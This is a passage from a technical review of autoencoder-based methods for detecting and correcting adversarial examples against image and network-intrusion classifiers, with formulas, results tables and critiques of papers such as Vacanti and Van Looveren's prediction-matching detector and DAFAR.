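Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, changed the score itself. In their setting, the model under attack is an autoencoder that learns normal network traffic and raises an alarm when it reconstructs traffic badly. The attack alters malicious traffic so that it doesn't trigger the alarm. It treats 235 packets as a 235 × 235-bit image, with one row per packet, and changes only the 32 columns that encode the time between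 packets.

Their Residual Localisation Detector ignores the total reconstruction error and measures how much of it falls in those columns:

$$S(x, \hat{x}) = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{timing columns}} \sum_i |x_{ij} - \hat{x}_{ij}|}{\sum_{j} \sum_i |x_{ij} - \hat{x}_{ij}| + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Because the score is a share, an input that is hard to reconstruct everywhere does not automatically look suspicious, as it can to MagNet's error detectors. If the error were spread evenly, the timing columns would hold 32/235 of it, or 13.6%. Bunzel and Siwakoti set the threshold at 16%.

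On 78,116 traffic windows, half of them attacked, the detector caught 99.72% of the attacked ones and raised two false alarms. But for one device, a smart bulb, the detection rate fell to 28% for port scanning and 24% for service detection. The test inputs existed only in memory, and when the researchers saved the altered traffic as packet files and read it back, rounding of the timestamps undid most of the attack's effect. A companion detector, an autoencoder trained only on clean timing data, still caught 98.6% of the saved versions.

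The high detection rate depends on knowing which packet fields the attack changes. The autoencoder trains on clean traffic, but the choice of columns is based on the one attack family in the test. Bunzel and Siwakoti acknowledge that an attacker could evade the detector by changing other fields, and they did not test an attacker who knew about the detector.

*AutoDetect* (2025) describes a detector for adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns covering a small area of an image. It divides the image into equal regions, computes the mean reconstruction error in each, and compares the largest with the distribution of regional errors in clean images. The patch can be anywhere in the image, but it has to be local. FGSM's perturbation covers the whole image, so there is no reason to expect any single region to stand out.

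## Training the autoencoder to preserve the classifier's prediction

MagNet trains its autoencoders to copy pixels and uses the classifier only afterwards, to compute some of its scores. In *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020) argued that copying pixels is the wrong goal, and trained the autoencoder to preserve the classifier's predictions instead. Their detector is the "adversarial AE" from Seldon, where both worked. In a grey-box test on CIFAR-10, it raised the classifier's accuracy on CW examples from 0% to 80.5%. The white-box results are much weaker evidence, because the attack never tried to fool the classifier and the detector together.

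### The case against copying pixels

An attacker looks for a small change in pixels that has a large effect on the classifier's output. Squared error measures only the difference in pixels, so an autoencoder trained to minimize it may reproduce the perturbation along with the rest of an attacked image. The classifier then makes the same mistake on the reconstruction. Vacanti and Van Looveren call this a fundamental flaw of pixel losses, because these losses do not guarantee that the reconstruction removes the perturbation.

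The argument is strongest for an autoencoder that copies well. The paper's CIFAR-10 autoencoder has a code of only 40 numbers, which is far too short for a faithful copy. Pixel training could still fail for a different reason. Squared error treats every pixel alike, so most of the 40 numbers may encode large areas of colour instead of the small details that the classifier relies on.

### The loss and the detection score

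Write $M(x)$ for the protected classifier's class probabilities on an image $x$, and $\hat{x}$ for the reconstruction. The autoencoder's weights $\theta$ minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, averaged over clean training images:

$$\min_\theta \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M(\hat{x})\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

The classifier's weights stay frozen, but gradients pass through the classifier to the autoencoder, which learns which pixel changes alter the prediction. Training needs no correct labels, because the target is whatever the classifier predicts, even when that prediction is wrong.

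The loss contains no term for pixel distance. The reconstruction can look like anything as long as the classifier makes the same prediction for it as for the original, and on CIFAR-10 it looks like noise at first glance. Vacanti and Van Looveren think this freedom neutralises the attack. The attacker tuned the perturbation to the class boundaries around $x$, but the reconstruction lies in another region of pixel space, where the boundaries have different shapes. Seldon offers an optional squared-error term, with a default weight of zero.

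The detection score is the same divergence, computed for each incoming image:

$$s(x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M(\hat{x})\big).$$

Take a classifier with three classes. On a clean image it predicts (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), and on the reconstruction (0.85, 0.10, 0.05). The score is

$$0.90\ln\frac{0.90}{0.85} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.10} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.05} \approx 0.0514 - 0.0347 + 0 \approx 0.017 \text{ nats},$$

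where a nat is the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. Now an attacker alters the image so that the classifier predicts (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). If the autoencoder cancels the effect of the perturbation, the reconstruction again gets (0.85, 0.10, 0.05), and the score becomes

$$0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.85} + 0.90\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.05} \approx -0.142 + 1.978 + 0 \approx 1.84 \text{ nats}.$$

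This is more than 100 times the clean score. Nearly all of it comes from the second class, which the classifier gives the highest probability on the attacked image and almost none on the reconstruction. The score also depends on how confident the wrong prediction is. An attack that stops just past the class boundary, with a prediction of (0.48, 0.50, 0.02), would score only 0.51 with the same reconstruction. The paper's appendix lists the search settings for CW but not the confidence $\kappa$.

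In Seldon's Alibi Detect notebook *Adversarial AE detection and correction on CIFAR-10*, the 95th percentile of the clean test images' scores is 2.67, so a score of 1.84 would not trigger an alarm. When the classifier is almost certain about an image, the score is roughly $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability it gives the same class on the reconstruction. A score of 2.67 then means that $q$ is about 0.07. So for roughly one clean image in 20, the classifier gives the original class little probability on the reconstruction. The code's default is the 99th percentile, according to *alibi_detect.ad.adversarialae*, Seldon's reference page for the detector. This sets a higher threshold, which means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks.

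*Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) sets out two conditions for a "purifier", a network that cleans an image before classification. The classifier should give a clean image the same label after purification, and it should give a purified attacked image the label of the clean original. The prediction-matching loss trains only for the first condition. An autoencoder that preserved every prediction, including the wrong ones on attacked images, would have a perfect training loss and would give every attack a score of zero. Detection works only if the autoencoder preserves predictions on clean images and changes them on attacked ones. The short code makes this plausible, but experiments are needed to test whether it happens.

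### Temperature and hidden layers

ResNet-56, the stronger of the two CIFAR-10 classifiers in the paper, is a deep convolutional network with 93.2% test accuracy. Both CIFAR-10 classifiers spread their probabilities over more classes than the classifiers for the simpler grey images did, and a vague target makes it harder for the autoencoder to learn clear class boundaries. Vacanti and Van Looveren therefore sharpen the target:

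$$M_T(x)_i = \frac{M(x)_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j M(x)_j^{1/T}}, \qquad T < 1.$$

MagNet's temperatures of 10 and 40 flatten the predictions instead of sharpening them. Seldon's source code sharpens the prediction on the original image but not the one on the reconstruction. With $T = 0.5$, the clean prediction (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) becomes about (0.994, 0.003, 0.003). If the reconstruction's prediction stays the same, the clean image's score in the example rises from 0.017 to 0.14 and the attacked image's score from 1.84 to 2.26. In practice the reconstructions would change too, because the autoencoder trains on the sharpened targets.

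On CIFAR-10, $T = 0.5$ worked best against CW and SLIDE, raising accuracy after correction by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. It made almost no difference against FGSM. Sharpening too much hurts, because the targets include the classifier's mistakes and a low temperature makes those mistakes look certain.

The second extension also matches one of the classifier's hidden layers. It takes the layer's feature map $F(x)$, converts it to a short probability vector $y(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W F(x) + b)$, and minimises

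$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M(\hat{x})\big) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(y(x)\,\|\,y(\hat{x})\big).$$

For ResNet-56, $y$ has 20 entries. Accuracy after correction rose from 80.5% to 81.5% for CW and from 81.6% to 83.6% for SLIDE. Vacanti and Van Looveren tried four layers, and the one closest to the output worked best, although the differences were small.

The published formula allows the second term to reach zero without any matching of hidden-layer outputs. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ together with the autoencoder, and if $W$ shrinks to zero, $y$ is the same for every image. The gains suggest that this did not happen. Seldon's code also adds the hidden-layer divergence to the detection score, but the paper defines the score using only the class predictions. The paper reports how the extension affects correction but gives no AUROC for it.

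### The comparison with squared error

To isolate the effect of the loss, Vacanti and Van Looveren trained the same autoencoder architecture once with squared error and once with prediction matching. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which has small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. All the attacks were untargeted and grey-box. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on the attacked images and on each autoencoder's reconstructions of them.

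| Dataset and classifier | Attack | Accuracy without attack | No defence | Squared error | Prediction matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CW | 99.3% | 0.6% | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| MNIST | SLIDE | 99.3% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | CW | 93.6% | 10.5% | 91.7% | 92.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | SLIDE | 93.6% | 0.0% | 92.1% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-10, simple network | CW | 80.2% | 0.0% | 60.2% | 75.5% |
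| CIFAR-10, simple network | SLIDE | 80.2% | 2.1% | 61.4% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | CW | 93.2% | 0.0% | 16.5% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | SLIDE | 93.2% | 0.0% | 16.6% | 81.6% |

The choice of loss barely matters against these attacks on the two grayscale datasets, but it matters a great deal on CIFAR-10, and more for the stronger classifier. Even a much simpler autoencoder, with one hidden layer on each side of the code, reached about 53% accuracy on ResNet-56 when trained to match the classifier's predictions. The same autoencoder trained with squared error reached about 10%, the level of random guessing.

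The squared-error autoencoder may have failed simply because its reconstructions lost details that ResNet-56 needs, whether or not someone had attacked the image. ResNet-56's accuracy on the reconstructions was close to chance and hardly changed with the attack, staying between 16% and 17% for CW, SLIDE and all three strengths of FGSM. These results don't show that the autoencoder copied the perturbation, which should have made ResNet-56 wrong on nearly every reconstruction, as it was on the attacked images themselves. Its accuracy on reconstructions of clean images would show which explanation is right, but the paper does not report it.

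The experiment shows that prediction matching makes far better use of a short code than squared error does. It is not a comparison with MagNet, because MagNet's CIFAR-10 autoencoders were trained on squared error but did not shrink the image.

Testing FGSM at three strengths adds less evidence than it seems to. On ResNet-56, accuracy after correction was 78.8% at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 77.7% at $\epsilon = 0.3$, and the undefended classifier's accuracy was already close to 0% at the smallest setting. The appendix also lists 1,000 iterations for FGSM, which makes no sense for a single-step attack. The attack software may have searched for the smallest step that worked, up to a limit of $\epsilon$, in which case many of the attacked images would be the same at all three settings. For SLIDE, the experiments set the percentile to 80 on every dataset, even though the attack's strength depends on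 the percentile.

On MNIST the autoencoder corrected some of the classifier's mistakes on clean images, although it was trained to reproduce the classifier's predictions. The classifier was right on 99.44% of the reconstructed test images, compared with 99.28% of the originals, a net gain of 16 digits in 10,000. Most likely, the short code could not represent whatever made a few odd digits misleading. This is a disadvantage for detection, because a clean image whose label is corrected gets a high score, just as an attack does.

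### Detection compared with correction

The accuracies in the table come from sending every attacked image through the autoencoder, whatever its score. They measure correction, while the AUROCs below measure detection. The CIFAR-10 rows are for ResNet-56 and the basic version of the detector.

| Dataset | Attack | Grey-box AUROC | White-box AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CW | 0.999 | above 0.97 |
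| MNIST | SLIDE | 0.999 | above 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST | CW | about 0.984 | 0.854 |
| Fashion-MNIST | SLIDE | about 0.984 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 0.930 | 0.767 |
| CIFAR-10 | SLIDE | 0.888 | 0.727 |

The attacks that the autoencoder corrects more often are not always easier to detect. On ResNet-56, it corrected SLIDE examples slightly more often than CW examples, but the detector was worse at distinguishing SLIDE examples from clean images. Grey-box AUROC on CIFAR-10 was also well below the near-perfect figures for MNIST.

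Seldon's notebook gives a better idea of how the whole system performs, with only flagged images getting a corrected label. It mixes 1,600 clean CIFAR-10 images with 400 CW examples and uses the 95th-percentile threshold. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 82.05%, a net gain of 165 images. About 80 of the clean images should exceed the threshold, so the number of attacked images repaired ranges from 165 (41%) if none of those 80 lost a correct label to about 245 (61%) if all of them did. The true figure is probably closer to 61%, since a score above 2.67 usually means that the label changes. Sending all 400 attacked images through the autoencoder would have repaired about 320, so the threshold missed many attacks that the autoencoder could have corrected.

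### What the white-box attack aimed at

In the white-box test, the attacker followed gradients through the autoencoder and the classifier to change the label of the *reconstruction*. CW and SLIDE cut accuracy on the reconstructions to almost 0% on every dataset. But the attacker did not try to change the label of the attacked image itself, and that label usually stayed correct. ResNet-56 correctly classified 90.6% of the CW images and 92.3% of the SLIDE images, compared with 93.2% without an attack.

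If such an image falls below the detector's threshold, the full system uses the classifier's label, which is nearly always right. If the image is above the threshold, the detector flags it and the system uses the label of the reconstruction, which is wrong. If the operator rejected flagged images instead of relabelling them, the attack would cause false alarms but very few wrong labels. The paper gives no accuracy for the full system under this attack.

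The attack also raises its own detection score, because it pushes the prediction on the reconstruction away from the prediction on the image, and the score measures the distance between the two. In the three-class example, a prediction of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) on the image and (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) on the reconstruction would score 2.46, more than the 1.84 of the grey-box attack. The measured AUROC was still lower than in the grey-box test. This may be because CW searches for the smallest change that works and can stop as soon as the reconstruction's label flips. If the prediction on the reconstruction is (0.45, 0.50, 0.05), the score is only 0.51.

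A serious attacker wants a wrong label *and* a low score, and these goals do not conflict. The attacker needs the classifier to make the same mistake on the image and on its reconstruction. If the image gets (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) and the reconstruction (0.10, 0.85, 0.05), the score is 0.017, exactly as for the clean image in the example. The correction step would not help either, because both labels are wrong. With $A$ for the autoencoder and $g$ for the CW term that stays positive until the target label wins, such an attack could minimise

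$$\|\delta\|_p + c\, g(x+\delta) + d\, g(A(x+\delta)),$$

with the same target label in both terms. Rojas (2025), in *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, uses another joint objective, a version of PGD that combines the classifier's loss with the detector's score. In his experiments, which did not include the prediction-matching autoencoder, every detector failed against it on two of four datasets.

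Vacanti and Van Looveren showed that an attacker can achieve either half of this goal separately. Grey-box attacks fool the classifier on nearly every image, and white-box attacks fool it on nearly every reconstruction. They did not test whether one small perturbation can do both. A joint attack would probably need a larger perturbation, because examples made for one half mostly fail on the other, which suggests that the two require different changes. The increase might be modest, as it was for Carlini and Wagner's joint attack on MagNet.

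The AUROC of 0.73 to 0.77 on CIFAR-10 therefore applies to images from an attack that targeted the reconstruction alone. The detector could do worse against an attacker who pursues both goals. Such an attacker could push scores down to the level of clean images, which would bring the AUROC to 0.5 or lower.

It is also unclear which images these white-box figures cover. The paper says only that the original and attacked test sets were combined. The notebook's code for the grey-box curves drops every attacked image whose label did not change. Applying the same rule to the white-box attacks would have removed most of the images.

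Vacanti and Van Looveren took some comfort from how badly the white-box examples transferred. When they replaced the attacked autoencoder with a checkpoint from earlier in the same training run, accuracy on the reconstructions went from almost 0% back up to 67.6% for CW and 73.9% for SLIDE. They proposed keeping several checkpoints and letting them vote on flagged images together with the classifier:

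$$y = \arg\max_i \Big(\sum_j w_j\, \mathbf{1}[f(A_j(x)) = i] + \big(1 - \sum_j w_j\big)\, \mathbf{1}[f(x) = i]\Big).$$

Here $A_j$ is the autoencoder at checkpoint $j$, $w_j$ is the weight of its vote, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The attacker in the test targeted only one network at a time, as with MagNet's random choice among eight autoencoders. An attacker with white-box access could include every checkpoint in the objective.

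### A student reproduction

Wintel, Christ and Brenner (2020) rebuilt the method for a different dataset, classifier and attack in *Countermeasure with Autoencoder Detection*, a tutorial from a university course in Stuttgart. The dataset was STL-10, which has colour photographs of 96 × 96 pixels in ten classes, and the classifier was VGG16, an older convolutional network. They trained an autoencoder with a code of 100 numbers on 8,000 images. They attacked only the classifier, using PGD with ten steps of 0.001, so the attack was fairly mild.

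| Images | Accuracy without the autoencoder | Accuracy on reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.7% | 55.7% |
| Attacked with PGD | 7.8% | 55.0% |

The autoencoder removed nearly all of the attack's effect, which supports the claim that clean training can neutralise a perturbation. But it lowered accuracy on clean images by 23 points. Wintel and colleagues attribute this drop to a lack of fine-tuning, though the small training set is another plausible cause. They regard the small gap between the two reconstruction figures as the more important result. Their code reverses the order of the two predictions in the divergence, so their loss differs slightly from the published one.

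They concluded that the approach works as a detector, but they computed no detection scores and set no threshold. Their own figures give some reason for doubt, because at least 23% of the clean images went from a correct label to a wrong one after reconstruction. A detector that compares predictions can hardly distinguish these images from attacks that the autoencoder has undone. A threshold high enough to keep false alarms at 5% would have to ignore most of these images, and probably many real attacks too.

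Neither this tutorial nor the original paper includes an attack on the classifier and the detector together. Correction by an autoencoder can be fragile on its own. In *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders* (2022), which tests another design, accuracy on the autoencoder's direct output drops drastically when an attacker follows gradients through the autoencoder. Accuracy on reconstructions was also near zero in the 2020 white-box test. The 2022 method does better by using the autoencoder's reconstruction error to update the image over several steps, instead of classifying the output directly.

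### Detecting harmful corruption

Blur or sensor noise can also cause a classifier to make mistakes without an attacker. Vacanti and Van Looveren tested their score on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with noise, blur, brightness changes and other corruptions at five levels of severity. They called a corruption harmful if it turned a correct prediction into a wrong one, and not harmful if the prediction stayed the same. A monitoring system that can distinguish the two is more useful than one that raises an alarm whenever the images look different, because a classifier can often still classify an image correctly after its brightness changes.

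The average score of the harmful cases was 2.9 to 5.9 times that of the harmless ones, depending on severity. At higher severity, the harmful cases scored slightly lower on average. Vacanti and Van Looveren attribute this to the size of the changes. A heavily corrupted image may lose so much information that the classifier makes a similar wrong prediction on its reconstruction, and then the divergence is small. This is awkward for monitoring, since the score becomes less sensitive as conditions get worse.

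The paper also reports a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution, and the test rejected that possibility at every level. With 10,000 images for each type of corruption, though, such a test would detect even a slight difference. The paper gives no AUROC or detection rate for harmful corruption, so it is hard to say how reliably the score would identify a single bad prediction. It does not compare the score with a simpler signal, such as the classifier's own confidence, which also tends to fall when an image is hard to read.

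### The method in Alibi Detect

Alibi Detect's documentation includes an earlier version of the idea, *Adversarial VAE detection on MNIST*. This example uses a variational autoencoder, which draws its latent code at random from a distribution that the encoder computes. It trains the autoencoder on the same divergence between predictions, with zero weight on the usual reconstruction loss. After a PGD attack on five digits, their scores are separate from those of the clean originals. Five digits are enough to demonstrate the method but too few to test it well.

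The current detector takes a trained classifier and either a complete autoencoder or a separate encoder and decoder. After training and setting a threshold, the user can get the scores and flags with or without corrected labels. The correction function returns the classifier's labels for the images, its labels for the reconstructions, and the final mixture of the two, so users can measure detection and correction separately on their own data.

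The package page for Seldon's *Alibi Detect* library lists the adversarial autoencoder for images and tabular data, and the version it gives for citation is 0.13.0, from December 2025. The paper claims that the method applies in principle to any vulnerable classifier, whatever the type of data, but all its experiments use images, as does the worked example in the library's documentation.

The detector in the Alibi Detect library accepts only Keras models, which run on TensorFlow, while the library's PyTorch support covers its drift detectors. The library also moved from the Apache licence to the Business Source License 1.1 in version 0.12.0, according to its release notes (Alibi Detect, 2024). The new licence restricts use in production, but researchers can still read the code and repeat the 2020 experiments.

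## Scoring the classifier's hidden layers and the latent code

A perturbation that is faint in pixels can be much larger in a network's features, the numbers it computes between the image and the label. This happened in the traffic-sign classifier of Martinović and colleagues. Prediction matching uses a hidden layer as an optional extra training target, but other detectors compute most or all of their detection score from features or a latent code. Three of them, published between 2020 and 2026, train their autoencoders only on clean images. Their results range from near-perfect detection to little better than chance, and much of the difference comes from how far the attack pushes the features beyond what is needed to produce a wrong label.

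### How a small perturbation grows

A classifier applies its layers one after another, $F = h_L \circ \dots \circ h_1$. The Lipschitz constant of a layer, $\mathrm{lip}(h_l)$, is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. These factors multiply:

$$\|F(x') - F(x)\| \le \mathrm{lip}(h_1)\cdots\mathrm{lip}(h_L)\,\|x'-x\|.$$

A layer's Lipschitz constant is the most it can multiply the distance between two inputs. If five layers each have a constant of 2, a perturbation can grow up to 32 times. Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020) argue in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* that the layers' constants exceed 1 in practice and that the whole network's constant is usually close to their product. They infer that attacked images should be easier to distinguish from clean ones in the later layers than in the pixels.

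The inequality gives only an upper bound, and most perturbations grow far less. An attack, however, searches for the directions to which the classifier is most sensitive. *DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect on 1,000 MNIST digits. Gaussian noise of strength 0.3 moved the deep features by an average $L_2$ distance of 36, while FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.3$ moved them by 103 and PGD by 96. If 0.3 is the standard deviation of the noise, the noise and FGSM both change the pixels by about $0.3 \times \sqrt{784} = 8.4$ before clipping, so FGSM moved the features almost three times as far with a perturbation of about the same size. PGD is the stronger attack but moved the features slightly less than FGSM, so distance in feature space is a poor guide to how dangerous an attack is.

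This supports placing the autoencoder deep inside the protected classifier. It gives less reason to rely on the latent code of a separate autoencoder, because a grey-box attacker has not searched for perturbations that the separate encoder would amplify. *Detecting Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks With Mutual Information Neural Estimation* even trains a separate autoencoder to give an image and its attacked version similar codes, since the classifier's features for the two will differ.

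A detector that uses the classifier's features may also stop working if the operator replaces the classifier, because the features change. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) trains a small correction to make the new classifier's features resemble those the detector learned on. Across the paper's experiments, this gave a higher overall AUROC than training a new detector from scratch, although training from scratch remained competitive when very little data was available.

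### One autoencoder per layer

Some detectors compare an image's features with a reference set, which often requires storing adversarial examples or building complex graphs of neighbouring points (*A Few Large Shifts*, 2025). Wójcik and colleagues instead train autoencoders to represent the clean features. They leave the protected classifier unchanged and put one autoencoder at the end of each of its main groups of layers. Each autoencoder compresses the activations $a_l(x)$ of its group's last layer to a code of 64 numbers and rebuilds them from that code.

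These are Wasserstein autoencoders, whose training loss has the form

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|a_l(x_i) - D_l(E_l(a_l(x_i)))\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{MMD}.$$

The second term, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far the distribution of the codes is from a chosen one, typically a Gaussian. Other Wasserstein autoencoders use a discriminator for this purpose. After training, each layer supplies two numbers for an incoming image:

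$$r_l(x) = \big\|a_l(x) - D_l(E_l(a_l(x)))\big\|^2, \qquad n_l(x) = \big\|E_l(a_l(x))\big\|_2.$$

The reconstruction error $r_l$ estimates how far the activations lie from the manifold of clean activations. The latent norm $n_l$ shows whether the code is unusually far from the centre of the clean codes. The DenseNet experiments use four autoencoders, which produce a list of eight numbers for each image.

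An external classifier turns these measurements into a detection score. In the supervised setting, it is a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between clean and attacked inputs. It uses the full latent codes instead of the two summary numbers, and it trains on 10% of the test set, including images from the same attack that appears in the other 90%. In the unsupervised setting, it is an isolation forest, the outlier detector that AEAE also uses, trained on $r_l$ and $n_l$ from clean images only. In both settings, the test set includes images with random noise, which count as normal, so a detector that flagged any kind of noise would score badly.

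The experiments covered two convolutional classifiers, DenseNet and ResNet-34, and three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar, but with 100 classes), and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Each table cell lists the supervised AUROC first and the unsupervised AUROC second.

| Classifier and dataset | FGSM | BIM | PGD | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 / 0.78 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.94 | 0.91 / 0.65 | 0.98 / 0.68 |
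| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.62 | 0.96 / 0.62 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.94 | 0.99 / 0.94 | 0.97 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.85 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.77 | 0.86 / 0.78 | 0.95 / 0.74 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 1.00 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 0.80 | 0.98 / 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.96 / 0.73 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.84 | 0.95 / 0.89 | 0.97 / 0.90 |

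The supervised detector caught FGSM and BIM almost perfectly and did well on CW. The unsupervised detector, which used no attacked examples, scored lower on DeepFool and CW, between 0.62 and 0.68 with DenseNet on the two CIFAR datasets. On every dataset, it detected DeepFool and CW better with ResNet, and PGD better with DenseNet.

The supervised detector may do better because it trains on attacked images or because it receives fuller latent codes. In an extra experiment that separates these explanations, Wójcik and colleagues trained it on just the reconstruction errors and latent norms. It still had an AUROC of 0.94 against CW on DenseNet and CIFAR-10, compared with 0.68 for the isolation forest on the same eight numbers. Those numbers therefore contain information about the attack, but a detector trained only on clean images can't tell which unusual combinations indicate it. The supervised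 scores apply to a defender who already knows which attack is coming.

Most of the unsupervised detector's performance came from the reconstruction error. For ResNet on CIFAR-10, the latent norm alone gave an AUROC of 0.46 against DeepFool and 0.50 against CW, no better than chance. Adding the latent norm to the reconstruction error lowered the AUROC against DeepFool from 0.83 to 0.78 but raised it against PGD from 0.70 to 0.77.

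Wójcik and colleagues also examined which layers reveal each attack. FGSM images leave the clean region early, and the activations after the first block are the most useful for detecting them. DeepFool, CW and PGD images stay inside the clean region for several layers, so the last layers are the most useful for detecting those. The amplification argument therefore holds only in part, because these three attacks stand out only after the perturbation has passed through much of the network, and many DeepFool and CW images hardly stand out even then.

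The supervised version of the method usually beat a detector that measures how far an image's features lie from the average for each class, but it did worse than that detector on DeepFool attacks against ResNet on both CIFAR datasets. The unsupervised version beat a test that adds noise to the image and measures how the class scores change, except against PGD, where the noise test reached 0.94 to 0.99. None of these experiments used an attack designed to evade the detector.

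### DAFAR: rebuilding the image from the classifier's features

DAFAR attaches a decoder to the classifier it protects. It splits the classifier into feature layers $E$ and output layers $F$, so the label comes from $F(E(x))$. The decoder $D$ reconstructs the image from the same features, which makes $E$ the encoder of an autoencoder as well. An attack that disturbs $E(x)$ enough to change the label should also distort the reconstruction $D(E(x))$.

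The training loss on clean images adds the two tasks together:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\|x_i - D(E(x_i))\|_2 + \mathrm{CE}\big(F(E(x_i)),\, y_i\big)\Big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Liu and colleagues describe the decoder as a plug-in that does not modify the classifier, but this loss trains the classifier and decoder together. A company with a finished classifier would have to retrain it, or train a decoder for frozen features and hope that they retain enough detail to rebuild an image. Joint training did no harm to accuracy on MNIST, where the classifier reached 99.24%, compared with 99.14% for the ordinary version.

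The signal then passes through a second autoencoder, $C$. DAFAR subtracts the reconstruction from the input to get an error image $e = x - D(E(x))$, and $C$ tries to rebuild that. Because $C$ has learned only from the error images of clean inputs, it should fail on errors with an unfamiliar pattern. The detection score is

$$s(x) = \|e - C(e)\|_2.$$

DAFAR can therefore flag an input with an unusual pattern of errors even when the total error is ordinary. It rejects inputs above the threshold. It sends the reconstructions of the remaining inputs back through the classifier and uses the resulting labels, much as MagNet does with its reformer.

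The published threshold is $\bar{s} + z\sigma/n$, where $\bar{s}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the clean training scores, $n$ is the number of images, and $z$ is 3 for MNIST and 2 for CIFAR-10. This formula would put the threshold almost at the mean and flag about half of all clean images, but the reported false-positive rates are 0.16% and 3.49%. A threshold of $\bar{s} + z\sigma$ would give about 0.13% and 2.3% for normally distributed scores, so the division by $n$ is probably a mistake.

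DAFAR's results are clearest for FGSM. It detected 100% of the attacked MNIST digits at every strength tested, and 100% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images at most strengths but fewer at the weakest. For PGD, JSMA and CW, Liu and colleagues plot the detection rates and describe DAFAR as being as consistent across attacks as MagNet and Feature Squeezing, a detector that compares the classifier's predictions before and after simplifying the image. They also tested detection and relabelling together against PGD on CIFAR-10, using equal numbers of clean and attacked images, and the combined accuracy was close to 100% at all strengths.

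The DAFAR paper concedes that the mechanism depends on the attack disturbing the features. If an image already lies close to a class boundary, a slight change in its features is enough to change its label, and the decoder still receives almost normal features. On CIFAR-10, the reconstruction errors of weakly attacked images overlapped with those of clean ones. DAFAR relies on the second pass through the classifier to correct such images, so its overall success rate, like MagNet's, is not a detection rate.

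Sharing an encoder also doesn't guarantee that a large disturbance spoils the reconstruction. For MNIST, the second pooling step outputs at least 1,024 features, more than the image's 784 pixels. Like MagNet's wider autoencoders, the network could therefore nearly copy an attacked image, and it would then detect nothing. The experiments suggest that ordinary attacks don't produce features that let the decoder copy the image so well. But the main threat model is grey-box, so the attacker has no reason to look for such features. Liu and colleagues justify this threat model by saying that attackers can rarely get full information about a commercial system.

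### DSVDD-AE: distance from the clean codes

Matsumura, Tarutani and Miyaji (2026), in *Adversarial Defense Using Latent Anomaly Detection and Image Purification*, score the latent code of a separate autoencoder. They build on Deep SVDD, or deep support vector data description, an anomaly detection method that trains a network to map normal data into a small sphere. With centre $c$, radius $R$ and encoder $E$, its usual loss is

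$$R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\; \|E(x_i)-c\|^2 - R^2\big).$$

The first term shrinks the sphere, the second penalises points outside it, and $\nu$ sets how many outliers are allowed. An input whose code is far from the centre counts as an anomaly.

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so DSVDD-AE uses ten centres, placed at random and then fixed. It also drops the radius and simply pulls each clean code towards the centre for its class. The better of its two versions, DSVDD-VAE, uses a variational autoencoder with a code of 128 numbers and minimises

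$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat{x}) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|z_i - c_{y_i}\|^2,$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 10^{-5}$. The KL term keeps the distribution of the codes close to a standard normal. The other version, DSVDD-CAE, replaces that term with a penalty on how quickly the code changes as the image changes. The reconstruction term matters for the sphere as well, because without it the encoder could ignore most of the image and still land on the right centre. For detection, the score is the squared distance to the nearest centre plus a small share of the reconstruction error:

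$$s(x) = \min_k \|z - c_k\|^2 + 0.1\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2.$$

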